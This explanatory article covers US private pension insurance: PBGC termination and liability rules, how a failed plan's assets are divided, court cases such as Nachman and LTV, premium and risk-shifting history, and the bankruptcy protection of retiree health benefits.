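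Congress added these tests in 1986. Under the original law, even a healthy employer could end an underfunded plan and leave part of the cost with the PBGC. Had the tests applied in 1964, Studebaker would have struggled to show that it could not stay in business, since it owned several profitable companies. It might have tried to qualify under the test for a shrinking workforce instead. If that failed, it would have had to cover the pension shortfall at once or keep the plan open and continue contributing.

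The PBGC can also force a plan to end without the employer's consent. The U.S. Code allows this if the employer has missed required contributions, if the plan will be unable to pay benefits when due, if an underfunded plan has made a large payment to one of the company's owners, or if waiting could unreasonably increase the PBGC's eventual loss. Once a plan has no money for benefits already due, the PBGC must move to end it. To end a plan, the PBGC needs either a court order or the agreement of the plan's administrator, and it can ask to become the plan's trustee.

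When a plan is ended early to limit the insurer's loss, workers stop earning new benefits and the guarantee limits take effect sooner. The power to do this exists because of the rule on who owes the shortfall.

### The whole corporate group's debt

Studebaker's agreement left workers with no claim on the company's other businesses. ERISA reversed this for plans that end in distress or at the PBGC's insistence. The U.S. Code's *Liability for termination of single-employer plans under a distress termination* makes the sponsor and every other member of its corporate group on the date of termination jointly and severally liable for the resulting debts, so the PBGC may collect the full amount from any one of them. A group generally consists of a parent and the subsidiaries in which it holds at least an 80 percent stake.

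Suppose a rich parent company intends to sell a struggling subsidiary, whose pension plan has a $50 million shortfall, to a buyer with little money. If the plan ends before the sale, the parent owes $50 million. If it ends a year after the sale, the parent has normally left the subsidiary's corporate group, and the PBGC can claim only from the subsidiary and its new owner. It may still pursue the parent if it can show that escaping the pension debt was a principal purpose of the sale. The PBGC can threaten to end the plan before the sale, which gives it considerable power to demand money for the plan or a guarantee from the parent in exchange for letting the sale go ahead.

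Group liability is worth little if the whole group is insolvent, because the PBGC is then mainly an unsecured creditor. The PBGC can absorb the loss because it also has premiums, investment income and the assets of the plans it has taken over.

### Dividing the money in the fund

A plan that ends short of money still has some, and the U.S. Code's *Allocation of assets* sorts its debts into six categories.

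| Category | Benefits |
|---|---|
| 1 | Pensions from workers' own voluntary contributions |
| 2 | Pensions from contributions that the plan required workers to make |
| 3 | Pensions that had started at least three years before the plan ended, or could have started if the worker had retired by then |
| 4 | Other guaranteed benefits |
| 5 | Other vested benefits |
| 6 | Everything else |

Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the plan pays everything in one category before any money goes to the next. Employers usually pay the whole cost of American company pensions, so the first two categories are often empty.

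Category 3 favours long-retired people for much the same reason as the South Bend plan did. It also limits the effect of late increases by counting each pension at the lowest level in the plan's terms during the last five years. If there isn't enough money to cover the whole category, its members share what is left in proportion to the present value of their pensions.

Workers who vest only because the plan ends fall into category 6, and an underfunded plan almost never has money left for them.

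Each member receives at least the guaranteed benefit. The categories determine how much of it comes from the plan's own money and how much from the insurer, and whether anyone gets more than the guarantee.

### One failed plan and three of its members

Suppose a company files for liquidation on July 1, 2027, and its pension plan ends the same day. None of the pensions includes survivor benefits.

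Ruth is 75 and retired ten years ago on $1,200 a month. Frank, a senior manager, retired on his 60th birthday, a few days before the filing, with a pension of $9,000 a month. The plan does not let anyone retire before 60. Denise is 55, still works for the company and has a vested pension of $2,000 a month from age 65. Of that, $500 comes from an increase that took effect two years and three months ago.

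Ruth's whole pension is in category 3 because she was already drawing it three years ago. Frank has nothing in that category because he was 57 then and could not have retired. The guarantee covers $5,273.87 of his pension, the 2027 maximum at age 60, and the other $3,726.13 falls into category 5.

The PBGC guarantees all of the $1,500 Denise had before the increase. Two full years have passed since the increase, so it also guarantees 40 percent of the extra $500, or $200. (The alternative of $20 for each year would give only $40.) That puts $1,700 of her pension in category 4 and $300 in category 5.

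The plan has 210 members: 100 in exactly Ruth's position, 10 in Frank's and 100 in Denise's. Assume that a pension of $1 a month costs $110 at Ruth's age, $170 at Frank's and $90 for Denise, who has ten years to wait.

| | Monthly promise | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 | $0 |
| Frank | $9,000 | $0 | $5,273.87 | $3,726.13 |
| Denise | $2,000 | $0 | $1,700 | $300 |
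| Present value for all 210 members | $46.5 million | $13.2 million | $24.3 million | $9.0 million |

If the plan is 60 percent funded, it holds $27.9 million. Category 3 takes $13.2 million, which pays Ruth and the other long-retired members in full. The remaining $14.7 million goes to category 4 and covers about three-fifths of its cost. The PBGC pays the other $9.6 million, so Frank receives at least $5,273.87 a month and Denise will receive $1,700 from age 65. No plan money reaches category 5.

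Members can still get a little more, because the U.S. Code requires the PBGC to share part of what it recovers from employers. If a plan's unpaid benefits exceed $20 million, the share depends on what the PBGC recovers from that plan's own employer. For smaller plans, including this one, it depends on an average from earlier terminations. If that average is 10 cents on the dollar, the PBGC adds about $903,000 towards the $9.0 million of unpaid benefits in category 5.

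Within category 5, the U.S. Code puts pensions calculated under the plan's terms from five years ago ahead of later increases. Frank's pension formula has not changed in that time, while Denise's whole loss comes from a recent increase. Denise therefore gets none of the $903,000. It all goes to Frank and the nine others like him, and is worth about $531 a month to each.

| | Promised | Received | Lost | Rule that causes the loss |
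|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | $1,200 | $1,200 | $0 | None |
| Frank | $9,000 | $5,805 | $3,195 | The monthly maximum and its reduction for age |
| Denise | $2,000 | $1,700 | $300 | The five-year phase-in |

The guarantee leaves out $3,726 of Frank's pension. Most of that, $2,840, is the reduction for starting at 60. The other $886 is the amount by which his pension exceeds the maximum for a 65-year-old.

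Frank would have done much better if he had been born four years earlier. At 64, after four years of retirement, his pension would have been in category 3 with Ruth's. If a pension of $1 a month costs $160 at that age, category 3 would total $27.6 million, and the $27.9 million in the fund would cover it. Frank would keep the full $9,000 a month, well above the guarantee maximum for his age, because the maximum limits only what the insurer adds to the plan's own money.

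Denise would still receive $1,700. The fund would have only $300,000 left for category 4, and the PBGC's bill would rise from $9.6 million to $15 million. At South Bend, by contrast, every dollar paid to retirees came out of the younger workers' share. Insurance moves most of that cost to the PBGC, which makes the priority for older members much easier to defend.

The filing date could hurt Denise, however. Suppose the company had entered Chapter 11 in January 2026 and ended the plan 18 months later. Her increase would have been only nine months old at the filing, less than the year that the phase-in requires. The guarantee on it would fall from $200 to nothing, and any pension she earned during those 18 months would have no guarantee either.

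### Employers that had promised only what the trust held

Most plans of the period had a clause like Studebaker's, which limited pensions to the money in the trust. After 1974, employers could question whether the PBGC insured such pensions. If workers were entitled only to what the fund could pay, the employer had arguably broken no promise when the fund ran out.

The U.S. Supreme Court answered this question in 1980, in *Nachman Corp. v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation*. Nachman had set up a plan for its unionised workers in Chicago in 1960. It made its agreed contributions and was paying for past service over 30 years, so it expected the plan to reach full funding in 1990. In 1975 it decided to close the plant, and it ended the plan on December 31, the day before many of ERISA's requirements took effect. The fund could pay only about 35 percent of the vested pensions of 135 employees,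 which averaged $77 a month.

Part of the insurance programme was already in force. If it applied, the PBGC would have to cover the shortfall in the pensions and could then claim reimbursement from Nachman. The company asked the courts to rule that it owed nothing. ERISA insured "nonforfeitable" benefits, which another part of the act defined as unconditional claims, legally enforceable against the plan. Nachman argued that its workers' pensions had always been conditional on the fund having enough money.

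The company won in the district court, lost on appeal, and lost again in the Supreme Court by five votes to four. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, distinguished a worker's claim from the chance of collecting on it. A creditor of a bankrupt company has a valid claim even if there is no money to pay it. The clause protected Nachman from having to add money to the plan, but it did not weaken the workers' claim on the plan, which could never have paid out more than it held.

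The majority also reasoned that Congress knew most plans contained these clauses, so Nachman's reading would have excluded most of the workers the insurance was meant to protect. The 1974 law capped an employer's debt to the PBGC at 30 percent of its net worth, which would have served no purpose if the insurance covered only employers that had already accepted full liability to their workers.

Nachman's complaint about fairness is harder to dismiss. The company had negotiated a limited promise with the union and made the agreed payments. ERISA then imposed a debt on it that it had never accepted, for work its employees had mostly done before the law existed. The appeals court held that the public purpose justified this burden, which Congress had taken some care to moderate. The Supreme Court reviewed only the meaning of the statute, not its constitutionality.

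The fund alone would have paid the workers an average of about $27 a month, rather than the full $77. Nachman's contract still protected it from a direct claim by the workers for the shortfall, but the PBGC could now seek reimbursement from the company up to the 30 percent cap.

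## 1976–1994: employers leave pension debts with the insurer

The cap that limited Nachman's debt to 30 percent of its net worth (its assets minus its debts) applied to every employer with an insured plan. Until 1986, even a healthy company could end an underfunded plan, pay no more than that share of its net worth and leave the PBGC to cover the rest of the guaranteed pensions. Congress at first charged every employer the same premium for this insurance, $1 a year for each plan member.

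### The guarantee as a put option

Suppose a company owes its workers pensions with a present value of $100 million, the pension fund holds $60 million, and the company's net worth is $20 million. If the company keeps the plan, it has to find the missing $40 million over the coming years. If it ends the plan, it pays the PBGC $6 million, and the PBGC has to find up to $34 million. (It pays less if some of the pensions exceed the guarantee.)

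A company gained by this only if its shortfall exceeded 30 percent of its net worth. With the same shortfall and a net worth of $200 million, the cap would have been $60 million, and the company would have owed the full $40 million. In general, if the pensions have a present value of L, the fund holds A and the company's net worth is W, the most that the employer could shift to the insurer was

the larger of zero and L − A − 0.3W

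This has the same form as the payoff of a put option, which is the right to sell something at a fixed price even if it is worth less. The company in the example hands over $66 million, the fund plus 30 percent of its net worth, and gets rid of $100 million in debts. Sharpe (1976), in *Corporate pension funding policy*, and Jack Treynor a year later analysed pension insurance this way. Both assumed for simplicity that the plan would end on a fixed date, according to *Corporate Pension Policy and the Value of PBGC Insurance*. A real employer could choose when to end its plan, which made the option worth at least as much as one with a fixed date.

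The option becomes more valuable when the fund's investments lose money, the company's net worth falls, or lower interest rates raise the present value of the pensions. An employer can also increase the option's value by promising larger pensions, contributing less to the fund, or choosing riskier investments for it.

The gain from risky investment is the least obvious. Take a fully funded plan with $100 million and an employer whose net worth is still $20 million. If the fund holds bonds that match its pensions, the option is worth nothing. If it holds shares, it might have an equal chance of rising to $130 million or falling to $70 million. If it rises, the employer has a $30 million surplus that it can use to reduce future contributions. If it falls, the employer can end the plan, pay $6 million and leave the PBGC to cover the other $24 million. On average the employer gains $12 million,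 all at the PBGC's expense.

An insurer would normally discourage this by charging more for a riskier plan. Harrison and Sharpe summarise Sharpe's finding that, ignoring taxes, shareholders cannot gain from underfunding a pension or investing it riskily if everyone who might bear the cost of a default behaves rationally. For instance, workers with a less secure pension would insist on higher wages. The finding does not hold if someone accepts extra risk without compensation, and the law put the PBGC in that position by setting a flat premium.

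### A premium of one dollar

The premium was also too low on average. Before ERISA passed, the Treasury and Labor Departments studied the plans that ended in 1972 and found that 19,400 people had lost a total of $48.6 million in benefits. In *The Economics of Pension Insurance*, written when he was the PBGC's chief economist, Ippolito (1989) calculates that losses on this scale required a premium of about $1.75, but Congress set it at $1.

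Even $1.75 would have been too little before long:

| Year | Premium per member | PBGC deficit at year-end, in 1986 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | $1.00 | $47 million |
| 1978 | $2.60 | $207 million |
| 1981 | $2.60 | $226 million |
| 1984 | $2.60 | $481 million |
| 1985 | $2.60 | $1,378 million |
| 1986 | $8.50 | $3,826 million |

In 1982 the PBGC asked for a premium of $6 per member, but Congress did not change the premium until 1986. The following year the PBGC estimated that it needed $25.64 per member, rising with wages, to pay off its deficit and cover the next 30 years of claims.

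Most of the deficit came from a few companies, largely in the steel industry. According to Ippolito, the 12 largest claims made up 76 percent of the total through 1986, and steel companies accounted for 78 percent. He also found a handwritten note from August 1977 in which staff listed almost $1 billion of pension underfunding in the steel industry and warned of a catastrophe for the PBGC if the industry failed.

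### How the funds came to be so empty

Wisconsin Steel is a real example of the sale described earlier, in which a rich parent sells a struggling subsidiary along with its pension debt. The mill belonged to International Harvester, which made trucks and farm machinery. The mill was losing money and needed a large investment that its parent did not want to make. Closing it and ending the pension plan would have left International Harvester facing an estimated $86 million in unfunded pensions.

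In 1977 International Harvester sold the mill instead to subsidiaries of Envirodyne, a small, unprofitable company that had a net worth of $8.5 million and had never made steel. Envirodyne paid mostly with promissory notes secured by the mill's assets. When Envirodyne defaulted in 1980, International Harvester seized those assets, the mill went bankrupt, and its pension plans ended with a $55 million shortfall in guaranteed benefits. The PBGC sued International Harvester, arguing that the company had kept substantial control of the mill and had sold it mainly to escape the pensions. Ippolito reports that the suit was still pending in the autumn of 1988.

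The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could let a company in difficulty skip its pension contributions in up to five years out of fifteen, and Rath Packing, a meat packer, received waivers for the full five. When Rath ended its plans in 1982, their assets covered 16 percent of the guaranteed pensions. The waived contributions came to $29.5 million, about half of the $59.8 million that the PBGC had to cover. The IRS had little reason to refuse such waivers, since a company that contributes less to its pension fund usually pays more tax.

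Allis-Chalmers, which made farm equipment, emptied its fund without any waivers. Its plan for members of the United Auto Workers ended in 1985 with less than 2 percent of what it owed, enough to pay existing retirees for about two months. Yet the company had never broken ERISA's funding rules. As at Studebaker, the plan paid a fixed sum for each year of service, and the company and the union raised that sum every few years. The rules did not require the company to fund these increases in advance, and gave it up to 30 years to pay for them afterward. Ippolito notes that this was much longer than the average plan member had left to live, because most members were retired or close to it.

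Steel and car workers also had pensions that started early if their plant closed. At Alan Wood Steel, which ended its main plan in 1977, a 50-year-old with 30 years of service could draw a full pension when the plant closed, 15 years before the normal retirement age. Full pensions paid before 65 accounted for 27 percent of the PBGC's $34.8 million loss on that plan, and for about a quarter of its losses on 18 large plans that ended by 1981. Such a promise costs an employer very little while the plant stays open, and if the employer fails when the plant closes, the PBGC pays.

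These companies were all in serious trouble, and there is little evidence that healthy companies used the 30 percent cap to shed their pensions. Almost 75,000 plans ended between 1975 and 1987, and fewer than 2 percent left unfunded benefits to the PBGC, according to *Federal Insurance of Private Pension Benefits* (1987), a Congressional Budget Office report. In 1985 the PBGC could identify only eight companies with at least $5 million to gain from the cap, and it already considered seven of them very likely to fail. A company whose pension shortfall exceeds 30 percent of its net worth is usually in poor health. The funding rules were a more expensive flaw, because they allowed weak companies to reach bankruptcy with almost nothing in their pension funds.

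### LTV and the follow-on plans

The largest claim came from the LTV Corporation, a steelmaker that entered Chapter 11 in July 1986 and stopped paying for its retirees' health care. Three of its pension plans were short by almost $2.3 billion, of which the PBGC insured about $2.1 billion. LTV wanted to pass this debt to the PBGC but could not end the plans itself, because two of them were part of agreements with the United Steelworkers. Instead, it told the PBGC that it could no longer fund the plans fully.

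The PBGC wanted to end the plans quickly because it expected LTV to close more plants. The closures would entitle workers to early pensions worth between $300 million and $700 million, of which the PBGC would have to cover up to $500 million. It asked a federal court to end the plans, LTV consented, and they ended on January 13, 1987.

Some workers and retirees lost benefits that the PBGC did not guarantee, and the Steelworkers sued LTV to recover them. In the settlement, LTV agreed to pay retirees most of the difference between their old pensions and what the PBGC paid. Current workers regained 75 percent of their lost shutdown benefits and some other benefits in full. The PBGC calls an arrangement like this a follow-on plan.

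In the earlier example of a plan with a $40 million shortfall, suppose the guarantee covers $90 million of the $100 million in pensions. When the plan ends, the PBGC pays $30 million and the workers are left $10 million short. If the employer sets up a new plan that pays the missing $10 million, the workers lose nothing. The employer now owes $10 million instead of $40 million, plus anything the PBGC can recover from the employer.

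The PBGC had opposed follow-on plans since 1979, when the manufacturer AlloyTek and its union agreed to replace whatever workers lost in a termination. Ippolito explains the policy in terms of coinsurance, the part of a loss that an insured person still bears. Even with a guarantee, workers usually lose a good deal when a plan ends, because their pensions stop growing with their pay and service. He puts the loss at 25 to 75 percent of what the pension would be worth if the plan continued. This loss gives a union a strong reason to resist a termination and an employer that wants to keep good workers a reason to avoid one, but a follow-on plan removes both reasons by replacing what workers lose.

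In September 1987 the PBGC ordered LTV to take the three plans back, on the grounds that the follow-on plans abused the insurance and that the steel industry had recovered. LTV refused, and two lower courts sided with it. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the PBGC in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation v. LTV Corp.*

ERISA allows the PBGC to restore a terminated plan whenever it considers this appropriate and consistent with its duties. LTV argued that only an improvement in the employer's finances could justify such an order, but the Court found no such limit in the law. The PBGC's statutory purposes include encouraging employers to continue their plans and keeping premiums low, and the Court thought it reasonable to believe that follow-on plans would work against both. Workers who expected a follow-on plan to replace their lost benefits would object less to a termination, or to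 financial decisions that made one likely. More plans would then end, and other employers would pay for them through higher premiums.

Justice Stevens dissented. He accepted this reasoning for a plan that an employer ends by choice, but the PBGC itself had ended LTV's plans. He argued that workers could hardly have tolerated years of underfunding in the hope that a future union would win back their losses after the PBGC took over the plans. He added that a company in Chapter 11 needs its workforce to cooperate, and that it should not matter to the PBGC whether the company spends its money on wages, machinery or pensions.

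Stevens's point about spending is hard to answer, because the PBGC could not have stopped LTV from giving its workers an equally expensive pay rise. His description of the termination as involuntary is less convincing, because although the PBGC started the proceedings, LTV wanted the termination and brought it about by announcing that it would stop funding the plans. Under his proposed rule, any employer could have obtained the same result by asking the insurer to act first.

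Eight of the nine justices agreed that the PBGC could lawfully act against follow-on plans. Two of them, Byron White and Sandra Day O'Connor, would have sent the case back because they thought the PBGC had also relied on LTV's recovery without properly showing it. When the case returned to District Judge Sweet, LTV continued to resist taking back one plan, which it said had run out of money. The PBGC had already left a fourth LTV plan terminated for a similar reason. An order to restore a plan helps only if the employer can afford to run it, and LTV's pension debts returned to the PBGC after the company failed in the early 2000s.

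### The reforms of 1986, 1987 and 1994

Congress changed the terms of the insurance three times. The table applies each set of rules to the employer with a $40 million shortfall and a net worth of $20 million, assuming the PBGC guarantees all the pensions.

| Law | When an employer could end an underfunded plan | What the employer owed | Yearly premium per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | At any time | $6 million | $1 |
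| 1986 | Only in financial distress | $30 million | $8.50 |
| 1987 | In distress, with a stricter test in Chapter 11 | $40 million | $16, plus up to $34 for underfunding |
| 1994 | No change | $40 million | $19, plus a charge for underfunding with no cap after a transition |

The distress tests of 1986 stopped healthy companies from leaving their pension debts with the PBGC. Ippolito doubts that this saved much money, because ten of the 12 largest claims up to then came from companies in bankruptcy, and the other two might have passed one of the other tests. Van Binsbergen, Novy-Marx and Rauh write in *Financial Valuation of PBGC Insurance with Market-Implied Default Probabilities* that a bankrupt company can still "put" its pension assets and debts to the PBGC.

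Raising what employers owed, first to 75 percent of the PBGC's cost and then to all of it, also achieved less than it might seem, because the PBGC has historically recovered about 10 percent of its claims on failed companies. At that rate, it would collect $4 million on a $40 million claim, less than the $6 million that a solvent employer would have paid under the old cap.

The Pension Protection Act of 1987 tied part of the premium to underfunding for the first time, at $6 for each $1,000 of shortfall. But it capped the total premium at $50 per member, so the charge stopped rising once a plan was short by about $5,700 per member. LTV's four plans covered about 100,000 people and were short by more than $2 billion, or over $20,000 per person. At the maximum premium, LTV would have paid around $5 million a year.

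The 1987 act probably did more through its rules on funding:

- Employers had to pay for benefit increases and shutdown pensions much faster. They had 7 years to fund shutdown pensions, where the old rules allowed 15.
- A plan less than 60 percent funded could not raise flat benefits unless the employer posted security for the cost.
- The tax authorities could waive contributions in only three years out of fifteen.
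- If an employer missed contributions of more than $1 million, the PBGC could claim a lien on its property, which would make it a secured creditor for that amount.

Each rule had a gap. Employers could take 18 years to fund shortfalls that already existed in 1988, and Congress gave steel companies, the source of most past claims, a five-year exemption from the new standards. Ippolito also expected banks to notice a company's difficulties before the PBGC did and take liens on all the company's assets, which would leave nothing for the PBGC.

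By the early 1990s, underfunding in plans with a single sponsor exceeded $30 billion, $13 billion of it at financially troubled companies, according to a speaker on a 1992 panel recorded in the Society of Actuaries' *Government Pension Guarantees*. Insured plans as a whole were in good condition. EBRI, a research institute on employee benefits, counted $1.3 trillion in assets against $900 billion in pension debts. But the PBGC can collect only premiums from a healthy company, so that company's surplus doesn't help workers at a failing one.

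The Retirement Protection Act of 1994 phased out the cap on the underfunding charge. It also required badly funded plans to make up their shortfalls faster and tell their members about them. Plans could avoid these requirements by reaching 90 percent funding under official formulas that often overstated their funding. *Guaranteed Trouble* (Brown 2007) estimates that as much as 90 percent of the true shortfall was exempt from the charge until Congress changed the rules in 2006.

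### Did insurance make employers take more risk?

The put-option theory predicts that weak employers will contribute less, promise more and take more investment risk. This danger was already present in the union's original proposal for insurance. The evidence is mixed and differs across the three behaviours.

Ippolito's figures allow a rough comparison of contributions before and after federal insurance. Plans that ended without enough money in 1972, before the insurance existed, held on average 47 percent of what they owed. Plans that the PBGC had taken over more recently averaged 41 percent when it studied them in 1987. The real decline was probably larger, because the 1972 figure counts unvested pensions among the debts, which makes those plans look worse, and higher interest rates in the 1980s made the later plans look better. But the later group also included many steelmakers with old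 workforces and shrinking businesses, and such companies might have underfunded their plans even without insurance.

Rath and Allis-Chalmers show that failing companies could contribute very little, and the shutdown pensions show that expensive promises could fall on the insurer. These cases don't prove that insurance caused companies to act this way. A company short of cash has good reason to delay pension contributions whether or not the pensions are insured, as Studebaker did by restarting its 30-year schedule. The cases also come from failed plans, so they leave out weak companies that kept contributing and recovered.

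Researchers have studied investment more closely, and much of what they have found contradicts the simple prediction. Rauh (2009), in *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management*, found that American companies with poor credit ratings and badly funded pension plans kept more of the plans' money in cash and government debt, while strong companies with well-funded plans held more shares. Individual companies also followed this pattern as their finances changed over time. Rauh concluded that companies' desire to avoid financial distress explained considerably more of the variation in investment than attempts to shift risk to the insurer.

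Weak companies have good reason to be cautious, because if the fund loses money, the law requires larger contributions just when the company can least afford them, which could bankrupt it. Since 1986 an employer has generally had to be in or near bankruptcy to use the put option. By then its shareholders have usually lost most of their money, and its managers may lose their jobs. The $12 million average gain in the earlier example depended on the company being able to hand over its plan and carry on as before.

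Li, Yao and Ying (2024) cite two other studies in which companies at greater risk of bankruptcy took less risk with their pension funds. They add that company pension funds invested aggressively in the 1950s and 1960s, before the PBGC existed, so its insurance cannot be the only reason for aggressive investing.

*Risk shifting in pension investment* reaches a different conclusion by concentrating on extreme cases. It argues that gambling with the fund makes sense only if the employer is in distress and the plan is severely underfunded, and it finds evidence of risk shifting in American plans that meet both conditions. The effect is weaker in Britain, where the insurance premium depends on risk. That fits the theory, but the two countries' pension systems differ in other ways that could also affect investment.

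Stricter funding rules bring more money into pension funds, but they may also lead some weak employers to take more investment risk. Ioannidou and Pinto found that plans given regulatory relief moved from shares into safer assets, and that the shift was greatest among active plans and those with financially constrained sponsors. An employer that must close a shortfall quickly but cannot afford the contributions may hope that gains on shares will close it instead.

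These findings are compatible if most weak employers invest cautiously and a few desperate ones gamble. Those few could still cost the PBGC a lot, since a dozen claims produced three-quarters of its early losses. But the investment studies do not show that weak employers are equally cautious about contributions and benefit promises, which account for most of the damage in the early cases.

### What the premium leaves out

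Since 1987 the premium has depended on the size of a plan's shortfall, but never on the chance that the employer will fail. Brown points out that Congress prohibits the PBGC from adjusting for that risk. The premium also doesn't depend on how the plan invests. A plan that holds bonds matched to its pensions pays the same premium as an equally funded plan that holds shares, even though the shares could lose a third of their value in a year.

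The PBGC's premiums also leave out a less obvious risk, which is that many employers may fail in the same recession, when a fall in share prices has often shrunk their pension funds as well. A private insurer would charge extra for that risk, so its premiums would exceed its average claims and it would make a profit over a long period. The PBGC had run a deficit for most of its history when Brown wrote. The studies he reviews estimate that a private insurer would have charged two to six times as much for the same cover.

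The size of that gap depends partly on the funding rules. Brown notes that if employers had to fund their plans better and limit their investment risk, a risk-based premium could be lower on average than the one they already paid.

Strong employers have long objected to subsidising weak ones. "Why should well-managed programs have to suffer with that?" the chairman of the PBGC's advisory committee asked in the Los Angeles Times (1986), when the agency's head was seeking premiums that varied with risk. The objection assumes that the scheme is meant to work like commercial insurance. Ippolito observes that Congress may instead have wanted to transfer money from workers in sound plans to workers in declining industries, and a premium that does not vary with risk does that well.

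Congress has continued to raise the rates. By about 2014, employers paid $49 per member plus $14 for each $1,000 of underfunding. One proposal at the time was to tie premiums more closely to what each plan might cost the insurer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Change Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation’s (PBGC) Premium Structure*.

Ippolito describes another way to price the risk without asking a government agency to judge which companies will fail. Bankruptcy law would put the first 75 percent of every pension promise ahead of all other debts, including secured loans. Banks would then lose money when a borrower with an underfunded plan failed, so they would charge that borrower more interest, and raise the rate as the company weakened or its shortfall grew. The insurer would normally have to cover no more than a quarter of the promised pensions. However,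 the weakest companies would pay the most for credit, and some might fail sooner as a result.

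## 1986–2018: retiree health benefits without a guarantee

The steelmaker LTV entered Chapter 11 on July 17, 1986, and stopped paying for its retirees' health and life insurance the same day. Federal insurance covered most of their pensions but not their health benefits. At a hearing that year, the Senate Aging Committee heard that many retirees who lost such health coverage could not buy a replacement at any price because they were already ill.

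### Why health cover had less protection than pensions

When Congress wrote ERISA, it chose not to require employers to vest health benefits. The Third Circuit's *In re Visteon Corp* (2010), a federal appeals court decision about a later bankruptcy, explains that vesting would have made health plans more complicated and expensive, and that Congress feared employers would respond by offering no coverage at all. Employers did not have to prefund health benefits either.

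The cost of health cover is also much harder to predict than the cost of a pension. An employer that promises $400 a month for life needs to estimate how long people will live and what its investments will earn. Rapaport notes that an employer that promises medical care must also forecast how much care retirees and their families will use and how fast medical prices will rise.

Suppose a retiree's cover costs $4,800 in the first year, the employer pays at the start of each year for 20 years, and investments earn 5 percent. The sum it needs on the day of retirement depends heavily on medical prices:

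| Yearly cost of the cover | Sum needed at retirement |
|---|---|
| Stays at $4,800, like a fixed pension | $62,800 |
| Rises 5 percent a year | $96,000 |
| Rises 8 percent a year | $127,100 |

An employer that set aside $96,000 because it expected health care prices to grow with increases of 5 percent would have only three-quarters of what it needed if the increases were 8 percent. An insurer could limit its risk by guaranteeing a fixed monthly sum, but retirees would then have to pay for any further rise in prices.

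### LTV's retirees and the law of 1988

The Third Circuit says 78,000 LTV retirees lost health cover. Keating's *Good Intentions, Bad Economics* gives 68,000 and adds that the company described the stoppage as temporary. About 5,000 steelworkers in Indiana went on strike in protest. The retirees could not strike themselves, so they depended on people who still worked at the company. On July 30 a bankruptcy judge restored the payments for six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Passes Bill Preserving Retirees' Pay*.

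In October 1986 Congress ordered LTV to keep paying retiree health benefits until May 1987, and it twice extended the order while debating a permanent law. In June 1988 Congress passed the *Retiree Benefits Bankruptcy Protection Act of 1988*, which added section 1114 to the Bankruptcy Code. The section applies to bankruptcies that began after the act became law, and a temporary measure covered older cases such as LTV's.

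Section 1114 requires a company in Chapter 11 to keep paying retirees' health, disability and life insurance benefits unless the retirees' representative agrees to a change or the court orders one. These payments rank as a cost of the bankruptcy, ahead of general unsecured creditors. The union that signed a labor contract normally represents the retirees covered by that contract. For other retirees, or if the union declines, the court appoints a committee of retired employees.

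The company must give the retirees' representative a proposal before asking the court to cut benefits. The proposal must be based on the most complete and reliable information available, include only changes that are necessary for the reorganisation, and treat everyone affected fairly. The company must also negotiate in good faith and give the representative the information needed to evaluate the proposal.

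If the two sides cannot agree, the court orders the cut only if it finds that:

- the company made a proposal that meets these requirements;
- the representative rejected it without good cause;
- the cut is necessary for the reorganisation, treats all parties fairly, and is clearly favoured by the balance of the equities, meaning the competing claims of fairness.

The court cannot cut benefits further than the company proposed, and retirees can return later to ask for an increase. The court must normally open a hearing within 14 days and rule within another 90. If it misses the second deadline, the company may go ahead with its proposed cut. The court can also allow interim cuts if the business could not continue without them.

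Suppose a company spends $1 million a month on retirees' health cover during ten months in Chapter 11. The court then lets it end a binding promise whose remaining cost has a present value of $60 million. The act forbids the company to deduct the $10 million of care the retirees have already received, so they have an unsecured claim for the full $60 million. If that claim pays 10 cents on the dollar, they get $6 million and still lose $54 million.

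Section 1114 mostly gives retirees time and a place in the negotiations. The worse a company's finances are, the more easily it can meet the test for a cut, because it can more readily show that it has to stop paying. In 2020 an Ohio bankruptcy court approved a settlement under which Murray Energy, a coal company, stopped paying for health cover for about 2,200 retired miners and their families. The law requires that benefits "as modified shall continue to be paid," but the court held that a settlement could reduce the payments to nothing, according to Cohen, Weiss and Simon's *Ohio Bankruptcy Court Allows Employer to Discontinue Retiree Health Benefits*. A procedure for cutting benefits cannot help much when there is no money to pay them. KFF's *Retired Steelworkers and Their Health Benefits* (2006) reports that about 200,000 retirees and spouses lost health cover in 2002 and 2003 after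 LTV and Bethlehem Steel went bankrupt.

### Benefits that the employer could cancel anyway

Courts disagreed about whether section 1114 protects retirees whose employer had reserved the right to cancel their cover. Visteon, a car-parts maker that was formerly a division of Ford, told workers in its benefit handbooks that their medical cover would continue during retirement, but also reserved the right there to end the plan at any time. Visteon entered Chapter 11 in May 2009 and asked the bankruptcy court to let it end benefits for about 8,000 people without following the section 1114 procedure.

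The bankruptcy court and the district court agreed. They reasoned that bankruptcy should not improve anyone's contract, so if Visteon could have cancelled the cover while solvent, insolvency should not give its retirees a right to it. Most courts that had considered the question took this view. In a 1991 case arising from LTV's bankruptcy, the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, had also let a company stop paying benefits once the union contract that provided them expired.

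Visteon stopped paying toward its retirees' health insurance on May 1, 2010. Retirees could stay insured if they paid the whole cost themselves plus a 2 percent fee. For those who gave the court their figures, this cost $671 to $2,013 a month, or 23 to 86 percent of their income. About 840 of the retirees the union represented were too young for Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, and the union said most of them were now uninsured.

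In July the Third Circuit reversed the decision. Section 1114 covers "any" retiree benefits under "any" plan. Congress wrote an exception for retirees with incomes of $250,000 or more who can find comparable cover, but none for plans that an employer could cancel. The court also relied on a 2005 amendment, which requires a bankruptcy court to restore benefits that an insolvent company cut in the 180 days before filing for bankruptcy, unless the equities clearly favour the cut. Other laws already stopped employers from cutting benefits they were bound to provide, so the amendment would have added almost nothing if it did not cover benefits they could cancel.

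The Third Circuit's reading of the text is stronger. The opposing view would also have excluded nearly all non-union retirees, because by the late 1980s employers were putting cancellation clauses in virtually every new plan. Congress knew this and had promised to protect LTV's salaried retirees as well as its union members.

Visteon would again be free to cancel the benefits after bankruptcy, because a company must then continue retiree benefits only for as long as it had bound itself to provide them. The court described section 1114 as a "microphone" for retirees, rejecting Visteon's description of it as a "hammer". The court thought retirees most needed a voice during a reorganisation, when banks and other creditors press the company to cut costs it might otherwise choose to keep paying.

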